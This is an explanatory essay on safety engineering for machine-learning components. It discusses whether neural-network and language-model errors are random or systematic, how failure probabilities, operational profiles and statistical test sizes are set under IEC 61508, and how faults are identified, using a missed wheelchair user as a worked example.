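Even if failures of ordinary software also arrive at random, they differ from a neural network's errors partly in what developers can do once they know about them. A programmer who finds an input that breaks a program can usually trace the fault and repair it. The developers of a classifier routinely know hundreds of images that it gets wrong, since they count them to measure its accuracy, and they may release it anyway. They have no separate fault to repair for each image. This is one reason some newer standards describe such errors as a shortfall in performance.

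The classification also changes what safety engineers have to demonstrate. Pai expects aviation authorities to demand numerical safety targets for learned components, as well as the rigorous development they already require of software.

Training a neural network also differs from writing a program in that developers can study how chance affects the result. They can repeat a training run with a different sample of data or a different starting point and compare the results. Programmers make mistakes unpredictably too, but nobody can have the same team write the same program a thousand times to see how the mistakes vary.

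### The same scene with camera noise

Two photographs of a motionless pedestrian, taken a moment apart, are different inputs to a neural network because electronic noise in the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel. The network may answer one correctly and the other wrongly.

Suppose the classifier's score for "pedestrian" exceeds its score for "empty road" by 2 on average in a certain scene, and noise makes this difference vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference falls below zero in about 2.3 per cent of frames, and the network then reports an empty road. In a darker scene, the "pedestrian" score might instead be 2 lower on average, and with the same noise the network would be wrong in about 97.7 per cent of frames.

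To the driver, the error looks random in the brighter scene and systematic in the darker one, although the network and the noise are the same in both. If the camera is working normally, neither error is a random hardware failure under IEC 61508, because no part has degraded. The random-arrival account covers both scenes if the noise counts as part of the input. It also covers the smoke alarm with the badly set threshold, which may sound on one test and stay silent on the next when the smoke is just dense enough to reach that threshold.

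### A language model that samples its words

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next, even though the parameters are identical and no hardware has failed.

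This is the best case for calling a learned error random, but it still doesn't meet the definition of a random hardware failure, and it is less random than it looks. The program normally draws its tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed. If everything else stays the same, the same seed gives the same text, so the seed is in effect another input that varies from run to run.

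Setting the model's "temperature" to zero removes the draw, and the program always takes the most probable token. Whether this makes the answer more reliable depends on the question. The table assumes a question with two possible one-token answers and independent draws:

| Wrong answers when sampling once | Wrong after a majority vote of three samples | Wrong at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | never |
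| 30% | 21.6% | never |
| 70% | 78.4% | always |
| 90% | 97.2% | always |

When the model gives the right answer more often than the wrong one, repeated sampling works like the redundant smoke detectors with independent defects, though less effectively. When it gives the wrong answer more often, voting makes a wrong result more likely. An engineer who sees only one answer cannot tell which row applies. Several runs would show how consistent the answers are, but consistency alone doesn't show that they are right.

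### Different answers at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, a language model often gives different responses to the same prompt. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. Running the request 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 that he was born in "New York City".

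The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 disappears because it is too small to register beside 10²⁰. Within a network the differences are usually tiny. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that they change the text only when two candidate tokens have almost equal probability, but after one different token the rest of the text can diverge. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent.

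The order of addition changes mainly because a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up its sums differently for different sizes. The server would give identical results for an identical set of requests, but a user cannot control what other people ask. Yuan and colleagues instead attributed the changes to parallel threads on the graphics processor, which may finish in a different order each time. However, Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical bits every time, and that the calculations a language model normally uses to answer a request do not depend on which thread finishes first.

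Other users' requests can affect the output of mixture-of-experts models even more directly. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of experts for a token can depend on the other requests in the batch.

These small differences can affect accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 hardware and software setups, varying the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size. In the bfloat16 number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers change the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. In the more precise 32-bit format, it fell to zero on the competition and 0.12 points on the larger set.

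Every component is working as its designers intended when the same request on the same machine occasionally gives a wrong answer. To a safety engineer this looks at first like an intermittent hardware fault, but changing the software removes the variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations responsible so that they add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a program for serving language models.

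The variation fits the definition of a systematic failure, at least where it leads to a wrong answer, because a design change removes it. A race condition is similar in that it also looks random but is caused by the design. The design change makes the answers repeatable, which helps with comparing copies and finding faulty hardware, but it doesn't make them correct. If the model's most probable answer is wrong, a perfectly repeatable server will give every user that wrong answer.

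### Two training runs with different seeds

Training also uses a seed, a number that typically sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in the seed can produce networks with similar accuracy that misclassify different images.

Suppose developers train 100 networks this way and 10 of them mistake a certain cyclist for empty road. Before a new run, we can reasonably say that the next network has about a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake. After the run, the network either makes it or doesn't, and will do the same whenever it receives that image. Delseny and colleagues, and Braband and Schäbe, are right that learning involves chance here, but that chance affects which network the training produces.

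Factory production also varies slightly, so one relay may have a weak spring and the next a sound one. If a manufacturer trained a separate network for every car, learned errors would vary from car to car in much the same way, and about one car in ten would fail to detect the cyclist. Carmakers normally train one network, test it and copy it, so either all of the cars fail to detect the cyclist or none do.

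## Can a learned component be given a failure probability?

Engineers can give a learned component a failure probability, even though its errors are systematic. The figure applies only to a particular use, because it depends on which inputs the component receives and how often. Testing can support modest targets, such as one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the extremely low ones that aviation sets for its most critical functions. Engineers can also get the figure badly wrong if they measure errors on single images and then assume that a system processing many images in a row will make those errors independently.

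### The definition

For a frozen model f, Pai defines the probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ Pr(x) × 1[f(x) is wrong]

The sum runs over every possible input x. Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and the second factor is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a sign detector is shown only four scenes, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and it always gets the last two wrong. Its failure probability is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1.

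Machine learning researchers know the same quantity as the generalisation error, the average loss on new inputs from real use. Here the loss has to be the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Pai proves that the two are equal for a classifier with two categories. The average loss is a sum over all pairs of an input x and a correct answer y:

Σ loss(x, y) × Pr(x, y)

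If each input has only one correct answer, the loss depends on x alone. Summing Pr(x, y) over y then gives Pr(x), and the error reduces to the definition of the failure probability. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) equates this error with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Where people disagree about the correct answer, some error remains whatever the classifier does.

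Under IEC 61508, only dangerous failures count, and only when the safety function is needed, so a learned component's overall error rate can differ from its failure probability. If 1 per cent of a camera's images contain a stop sign, a detector that never reports a sign is right 99 per cent of the time but fails every time it is needed. Engineers therefore have to calculate the failure probability using only images that contain a sign.

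### The operational profile

The probabilities Pr(x) form the operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in use. A different profile gives a different failure probability for the same component. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs finds an error rate of 6 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs finds 14 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the error rate on a random sample of its cats and dogs would be 9.3 per cent. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the error rates for cats and dogs by their shares of that population.

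The same is true of ordinary software, such as the program in the smoke alarm that misses smouldering fires. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

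A list of images that a network gets wrong does not give its failure probability. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) illustrates this with a cockpit warning that sounds too late for one combination of altitude, rate of descent and distance to the ground. The paper argues that a certification authority also needs to know how often the fleet meets that combination.

Engineers rarely know the profile exactly, but they can model it. Wiesbrock's method for driverless trains starts from a list of features such as weather, track and signals. Engineers estimate how common each feature is and describe how the features depend on one another (summer days are usually warmer, for instance). An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination, and testers use these probabilities to draw their test cases.

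Another approach carries the uncertainty about the profile through the calculation. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the demands into categories and applies the imprecise Dirichlet model to a log of past use. If m of the M logged demands belong to a category, the model puts the category's share of future use between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number the analyst chooses in advance. If s = 2 and none of 100 logged demands came at night, night-time demands could still make up almost 2 per cent of future use.

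### An aircraft braking aid

Pai applies the definition to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted part of an airport. A camera films the scene ahead, and a neural network detects "No Entry" signs in the images. The pilots are supposed to notice the signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as a minor failure. Pai uses a target from an earlier assessment of the system, which lets the system miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or 1 in 5,000.

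The requirement for the network follows from this target in four steps:

1. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 66 metres to stop if the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away, which leaves it a little over a second. Pai's design uses 12 images.
2. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.
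3. Pai assumes that the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, independently of the other images. The probability of at least 7 misses is then the sum of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ for k from 7 to 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12.
4. This sum reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

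A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would thus be good enough for a system that misses one sign in 20,000. The calculation is like the one for three smoke detectors and a voter, except that successive images take the place of separate detectors.

Pai also includes the network's failure probability in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to calculate how failures of parts combine into a hazard. In aviation, engineers normally include only hardware failures in this calculation. Pai justifies including the network by the definition above, under which a network can have a failure probability without any part of it wearing out.

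### When misses come together

The 12 images show the same sign from nearly the same angle, and Pai admits that they are not independent. Pai responds that the calculation is meant to set requirements, not to verify that the system meets them, so engineers would still have to test the finished system on realistic image sequences. Pai also argues that independent misses lie between the best case, where the network is always right, and the worst, where it is always wrong. By this argument, a network that meets the requirements would also meet the safety target.

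That last step fails if the misses are concentrated in a few approaches. Suppose that in 1 approach out of 100 a low sun shines into the camera, and the network then misses the sign in 90 per cent of the images. It does slightly better than required in all other approaches, so its average miss rate is still 0.1. Even if misses are independent within each approach, the results are very different from Pai's:

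| Approaches | Share | Misses per image | Probability that the system misses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.092 | 0.00003 |
| Low sun | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9995 |
| All | 100% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

This network meets the per-image requirement exactly, but the system fails on about 1 in 100 approaches, 50 times as often as the target allows. With the same average, the system would meet the target only if fewer than about 1 in 6,700 approaches were in low sun.

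The defence is partly sound, because Pai keeps the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation as a separate requirement, and testing whole approaches against that limit would reveal the problem. But the per-image figure cannot replace such a test, and developers who train a network only to reach 0.1 may find out very late that the system is unsafe.

### How many demands a test needs

Engineers can test the limit directly by running the system on n approaches chosen independently from real use. If its failure probability is p, it gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. They want this probability to be at most 5 per cent:

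(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After about 3/p demands without a failure, testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p. This means that a system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. For 99 per cent confidence, they need about 4.6/p demands without a failure.

The braking aid would need 3/0.0002 = 15,000 approaches. Pai instead calculates that it takes 26,393 independent samples to estimate the per-image miss rate to within 0.012, using a formula that Pai describes as pessimistic. Images from one approach are not independent, so these samples would have to come from nearly as many approaches. On these figures, testing the whole system takes no more approaches than testing the network image by image.

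A system that meets the limit can still fail the test. If the braking aid's true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, it has only a 47 per cent chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure. Engineers can instead plan a longer test that allows some failures. At 95 per cent confidence, a test that allows one failure takes about 4.7/p demands, and one that allows two takes about 6.3/p.

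Annex D of IEC 61508-7, an advisory part of the standard, applies the same formula to software that already exists. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table, which gives these figures for 95 per cent confidence:

| SIL | Demands without a failure | Hours without a failure, for continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

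Each figure corresponds to the strictest failure probability in the level's range. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, which a manufacturer could accumulate only by running a great many copies at once.

All of these numbers assume that demands are independent. A test on 3,000 video frames from 100 approaches may provide little more evidence than a test on 100 frames, and 100 demands without a failure support a claimed failure probability no lower than 0.03. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between test results can lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

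### Unknown inputs, rare inputs and very low targets

Critics of such figures object that nobody knows the operational profile well enough. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a change of profile from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour. Engineers may also be unaware of some inputs. Ladkin, who defends statistical evaluation, recounts a North Sea experiment in which researchers jammed GPS signals around a ship and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied on it for timing.

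Ladkin answers that developers of safety-critical systems have to know exactly what their software takes as input. This is harder for an image classifier. Its developers know that the input is a grid of pixels, but they may not know which features of the scene affect the classifier's output, so they may not know which features their test has to reproduce in the right proportions. The profile can also change after the test. Pai suggests stating how long engineers expect it to remain stable, since the failure probability is constant only for that long.

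Testing can also miss rare inputs. Suppose a network always fails in a situation that makes up 1 in 100,000 demands. A test of 30,000 demands has a 74 per cent chance of missing that situation. This matters little if the target failure probability is 1 in 1,000, because the situation adds only 1 in 100,000. It matters a great deal at SIL 4. The definition counts all failures equally, so it also matters a great deal if failures in that situation are much more harmful than others.

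Testers can include rare cases more often than they occur in real use and then correct for it, a method called importance sampling. If fog makes up 1 per cent of real use but half of the test, they give the fog results a weight of 1 per cent in the overall figure. They need to know that fog matters and how common it is, so the method does not help with situations nobody has thought of.

The most serious limit on statistical evaluation arises when the target failure probability is very low. Littlewood and Strigini, who otherwise support statistical evaluation, conceded in 1993 that even with better mathematics, nobody could confirm that a product met such a target before it had been used extensively. Daniels and Tudor quote this concession to support their own case.

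Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of demands the test needs. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure probability and updates it after the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the least favourable case that fits them.

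For example, an assessor may be 90 per cent confident before the test that a program fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and want 95 per cent confidence that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is exactly 0.0001 with 90 per cent probability and just above 0.001 with 10 per cent probability. About 830 independent failure-free demands are then enough, compared with 3,000 under the simple formula.

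The saving depends on the initial 90 per cent confidence. For ordinary software, an assessor might base that confidence on the quality of the development process. It is much less clear what would justify it for a network before anyone has tested it.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that, with some initial beliefs, the method cannot restore the required confidence after even one failure, however long the system then runs without failing. This is a serious drawback for classifiers, which nearly always make at least one error in a large test.

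### Combining several kinds of evidence

A failure probability from testing covers only the conditions of the test. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) propose including the other sources of failure, and the protection against them, in the same calculation. They argue that probability targets suit learned components particularly well, because some systematic faults are likely to remain and there are good methods for estimating how often those faults cause failures.

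Their example is a network that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The target is to show with 99.99 per cent confidence that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car in at most 0.2 per cent of cases. On the test alone, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. Two hundred misses would be exactly 0.2 per cent, but the limit is lower to allow for luck in the choice of images.

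Kläs and colleagues then change the assumptions one at a time. The car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. They assume that such cases make up 0.05 per cent of use and that the network always fails in them, which lowers the failure rate that can be allowed within Germany.

A monitor that flags doubtful answers recovers some of the lost margin. In the example, it catches 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5 per cent, but only 30 per cent is counted at the required confidence. The example also assumes that half of the use outside the intended conditions happens abroad, where GPS can detect it 99 per cent of the time.

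Finally, they suppose that 0.1 per cent of the labels in the test data are wrong and that every wrong label hides a miss. The permitted failure probability, as the test has to establish it, changes as follows:

| Evidence included so far | Permitted failure probability in the test |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| Monitor for doubtful answers | 0.0021 |
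| GPS check | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels | 0.0015 |

If engineers rely on the test alone, the wrong labels reduce the number of misses allowed from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. One wrong label in 1,000 therefore matters at this level of safety, although it would hardly affect an ordinary accuracy figure.

The 0.05 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation. Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone usually cannot provide it, so it has to come partly from expert judgement. If the true share were 0.2 per cent and none of those cases were detected, it would equal the whole target by itself, even if the network never missed a sign in Germany. They recommend using detectors that try to recognise unfamiliar images in general, but count no benefit from them in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions.

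Kläs and colleagues recommend a safety argument in which developers show both that they have met the target and that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Without the second requirement, developers could use a lenient target to justify leaving easily fixable problems in place.

### The dispute under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 does not exclude statistics from judging software. According to Daniels and Tudor, it recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4. Some engineers still conclude that statistics has no role because software failures are classified as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects this conclusion with the random-arrival argument.

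Supporters of statistical evaluation are also dissatisfied with the standard. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) find the information in Annex D "sparse and sometimes misleading" and set out to replace it. Ladkin also agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers cannot take a number from the annex's table without checking that the model's conditions hold.

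The two sides disagree about what engineers should do instead. Daniels and Tudor would rely on careful development, precise requirements and, where possible, mathematical proof that a program meets them. They cite the record of civil aviation, which assigns no failure rate to software. They write that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to meet its requirements. In the accidents where software played a part, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

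Ladkin replies with the example of a company whose industrial sensors have run for decades without a software failure. The software is older than the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so the standard nominally requires the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. The new program would have no record of use and might contain new bugs. The company could count the sensors' history as evidence of reliability only by making a statistical argument.

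The aviation record is strong evidence that careful development works for ordinary software, but that approach carries over poorly to neural networks. Proving a program correct requires a precise statement of what it should do, and nobody has one for recognising a pedestrian. Bensalem and colleagues add that proof methods do not scale to large networks, and that failures are so easy to find in networks that no one can expect a perfect one.

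In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings engineers cannot analyse. Statistical techniques could in theory be used for such software, but they remained controversial for safety-related software. The case for using them is stronger for a neural network than for ordinary software, because careful development does not make a network's errors rare enough to leave out of the failure probability calculation.

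## What counts as a fault when there is no full specification?

To estimate a failure probability, engineers have to be able to tell which answers are wrong. No specification gives the correct answer for every image a pedestrian detector might receive, so they rely on labelled examples, human judgement and safety requirements for the whole vehicle. These are usually enough to recognise a failure. The fault that caused it is harder to identify, because several defects in the data, the design and the requirements may have contributed, and correcting any one of them might have prevented the failure.

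### The full taxonomy

Laprie's definitions of fault, error and failure are part of a larger taxonomy, set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure against a system's function, which is what people intend it to do. The specification only describes that function, so a system can fail by departing from its specification or by meeting one that describes the function badly. In the second case the fault is in the specification, and people may notice it only after something has gone wrong. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

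*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a 2001 report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is dormant until an input activates it. The cause is "adjudged" because someone has to decide where the search for causes stops. An investigator who finds a programming mistake can still ask why the programmer made it. According to the report, fault is "a concept that serves to stop recursion", and a repair shop, a developer and a semiconductor physicist will each stop at a different place.

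The taxonomy sorts faults from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. Suppose that the training set of a pedestrian detector contains no wheelchair users:

| Viewpoint | Possible values | The gap in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Development or operation | Development |
| Place | Inside or outside the system | Inside |
| Origin | Natural or human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software |
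| Objective | Malicious or not | Not malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or not | Deliberate if the team left them out to save money |
| Capability | Accident or incompetence | An inquiry may have to decide |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent |

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values, and consider 31 of the 256 possible combinations likely. A gap in the specification fits this taxonomy easily, partly because the taxonomy counts omissions as faults.

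Other documents define these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the form an error takes in software. The error therefore comes before the fault, the reverse of Laprie's order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers language models that act through software tools, keeps Laprie's order but defines a failure as a violation of the service specification. An agent that sends a badly formed command and then corrects it has made only an error, but one that discloses private data without permission has failed, even if its final answer is right. This definition works well when someone has written the rule down, but it leaves out failures caused by a bad specification.

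### What takes the place of a specification

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely, refine the specification in steps and check each step against the one before. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, this assumption fails when a training set replaces the specification, because a training set is always incomplete. Training also includes no independent check, because it builds the model to be correct on the training examples, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow.

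Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write the missing specification, since people seem to learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples. Written rules can still cover part of the task. A rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, for example, would remove some false detections but would not help a detector tell a wheelchair user from a shopping trolley.

Labels define correct answers only for the images that developers have collected. People can judge nearly any image, since most would recognise a wheelchair user in a photograph, but nobody can look at every image while the car is driving. A requirement for the whole vehicle, such as "do not hit people", covers every situation but does not determine what the network must output for each image. If the network misses someone 200 metres away but detects them at 150, the car may still have plenty of time to brake.

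Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses a safety contract to connect the vehicle's requirements to the network's output. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for this purpose. Engineers have to state what makes something a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the system must detect one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. The contract then has the form:

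for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) must hold

A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, M(i) for the system's output, and G for the guarantee. For example, A might be that the pedestrian is within 60 metres and at least half visible. G might be that the system detects the pedestrian in at least one of any five successive images.

Nobody can check this for every input, so Burton also gives a statistical version. It requires that at least a minimum share of the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often they occur, also satisfy G. A single missed pedestrian violates the strict contract but may not violate the statistical one.

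The statistical version can also hide a serious defect. Suppose that 0.2 per cent of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and that the system misses 60 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of everyone else. The overall miss rate is:

0.002 × 0.6 + 0.998 × 0.005 ≈ 0.006

The system satisfies a contract that requires 99 per cent detection, although it misses most wheelchair users. Burton allows a contract to require that errors be spread equally across classes of input. This would expose the problem, but only if someone has defined wheelchair users as a class.

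The question is even less settled for newer AI systems. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list the lack of an agreed definition of failure as the first challenge. They would count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it by invalid reasoning, and they would count it as a success if a model noticed that its reasoning was unsupported and passed the question to a human. Someone who cares only about the final answer would call the first case a success.

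### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a woman in a wheelchair crosses a road at dusk. A car's camera films her, but the network classifies every image as "empty road", and the car does not brake.

An investigator can follow the events backwards. The car's failure was that it did not brake. The error that led to this failure was the car's internal picture of the road, which had nobody in it. That picture came from the network. In the taxonomy, a component's failure is always a fault in the system that contains it, so the network's failure was a fault in the car. Inside the network, the error was a set of activations that favoured "empty road", and the fault was whatever produced them.

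Seven things could be that fault. Three tests help to compare them:

| Candidate | Can an investigator locate it? | Does removing it remove the error? | Did it exist before the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only roughly | For this image, but other answers may change | Yes |
| Missing training examples | Yes, once someone looks for wheelchairs | Probably, after retraining | Yes |
| Wrong labels | Yes, by checking the images | Probably, after retraining | Yes |
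| Loss function | Yes, in the training program | Sometimes, at the price of other errors | Yes |
| Choice of sensor | Yes, in the design | A better camera might; a second sensor may only prevent the failure | Yes |
| Unstated requirement | Only by asking what people expected | Not until it changes the data or the design | Yes |
| Unusual input | Yes, in the recording | For this event only | No |

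Some researchers look for faults in the network itself with a method from ordinary debugging, which runs many tests and gives each part of the program a suspicion score. A common formula, called Tarantula, is f / (f + p), where f is the share of failed tests in which the part was active and p is the share of passed tests in which it was active. A neuron active in 80 per cent of failed tests and 20 per cent of passed tests scores 0.8. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) scores chains of connected neurons and then creates inputs that activate the most suspicious chains. It reports a fault detection rate of 96.75 per cent, compared with 89.90 per cent for an earlier method that scores single neurons.

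The result suggests that activating these chains can make a network fail. It is weaker evidence about why the network missed the woman, because the researchers designed their inputs to activate the chains. The location may also change when the network is retrained. Salay and colleagues point out that this can produce a network that behaves similarly but has a very different internal structure.

**Training examples and labels.** *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) notes that training data can be unrepresentative even when the program that trains the network has no bugs. Developers can test whether the lack of wheelchair images mattered by training ten networks on the original data and ten more with wheelchair images added. If nine of the first ten miss the woman and only one of the second ten does, the lack of images was a cause. Retraining a single network would give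 weaker evidence, because its answer might have changed by chance.

Alternatively, the images may be there, but with the wheelchair users in them unlabelled. An investigator can find the missing labels one by one. But if the labelling instructions mentioned only people on foot, the annotators followed them correctly, and the investigator would next look to whoever wrote the instructions.

A loss function can be plainly wrong. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a program that judged from photographs whether a car crash was minor, moderate or severe. It was right about 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among three equally common categories. An adviser on a programming forum found three faults, each a definite mistake with a definite correction. One was a loss function poorly suited to three categories.

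The loss function of a working pedestrian detector is more likely to be badly weighted. If 1 in 500 pedestrians in the training data uses a wheelchair and every miss counts equally, missing all of them adds as much to the loss as missing a random 0.2 per cent of all pedestrians. Giving wheelchair users more weight might cause more false alarms, so the developers have to choose a balance. Avižienis and colleagues call a harmful choice of this kind a deliberate, non-malicious fault, and observe that people often recognise it as a fault only after a failure.

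The fault could be the choice of sensor. A manufacturer may have installed only a camera to save money. If the image was too dark to show the woman, retraining the network on such images would not have helped. A radar might have prevented the car's failure by making it brake, but the network would still have made the error of classifying the road as empty.

**Unstated requirement.** If the requirements defined a pedestrian as a person on foot, the network may have met them. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* includes a similar case, in which a specifier leaves out a function, the developers never build it, and the system fails when a user needs it. The requirements need to be corrected, but that has no effect on the car until someone collects new data and retrains the network.

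**Unusual input.** The woman's image is the only candidate that did not exist before the failure. In the taxonomy, something outside a system can usually cause an error only if the system already has an internal fault, called a vulnerability. The car is also supposed to handle wheelchair users on public roads, so it would be strange to call her a fault. Avižienis and colleagues would call her image the activation pattern, the input that makes a dormant fault active.

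The tests rule out the input but leave several other possible causes. Research on programs that train networks badly suggests that this is common. *DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lists four possible causes when a network's weights stop changing during training, including a very low learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and unsuitable starting weights.

Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, searched for alternative corrections to faulty training programs. They changed one setting after another, trained each version ten times and kept the changes that did at least as well as the known correction. When only the known correction counted, the best tool for locating faults found 31 per cent of them on average. Counting the alternatives as well raised the best average to 61 per cent, so the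 tools had often proposed a working change that the benchmark did not list. These networks performed badly overall, which makes their faults easier to study than a single error, such as a missed pedestrian, in a network that usually works.

### Burton's causal model

Burton adapts the chain from fault to failure so that analysts do not have to choose a single fault. The model has five steps:

1. A cause lies in the training data or the network's design. For example, the data may no longer match the conditions on the road.
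2. The cause leaves the trained model with an insufficiency, such as a poor ability to generalise to people it has rarely seen.
3. A triggering condition in the input exposes the insufficiency.
4. The model produces a wrong output.
5. The rest of the system does not compensate for the wrong output, and this leads to an unsafe action.

Here the missing examples are a cause, the network's poor recognition of seated people is the insufficiency, and the woman at dusk is the triggering condition. The car fails only because no later check catches the wrong output. Software bugs and hardware faults in the computer that runs the network can also produce wrong outputs, but Burton leaves those to the existing standards.

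Engineers can intervene at several points in this chain. In Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector, some misses result from poor generalisation, which is partly due to an incomplete specification. The proposed remedies are to balance the training set during development and to compare the detector's output with other sensors during operation. Engineers would judge the training set by how well it covers the intended driving conditions, and the comparison by the share of dangerous misses it catches.

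The model is more useful for planning safety measures than for determining what went wrong in a particular accident. An analyst can include only causes that someone has thought of, and needs evidence for each link in the chain. Burton calls for both experiments and engineering judgement to establish these links. The term "insufficiency", which newer car standards also use, is no more precise than the contract that defines what is sufficient.

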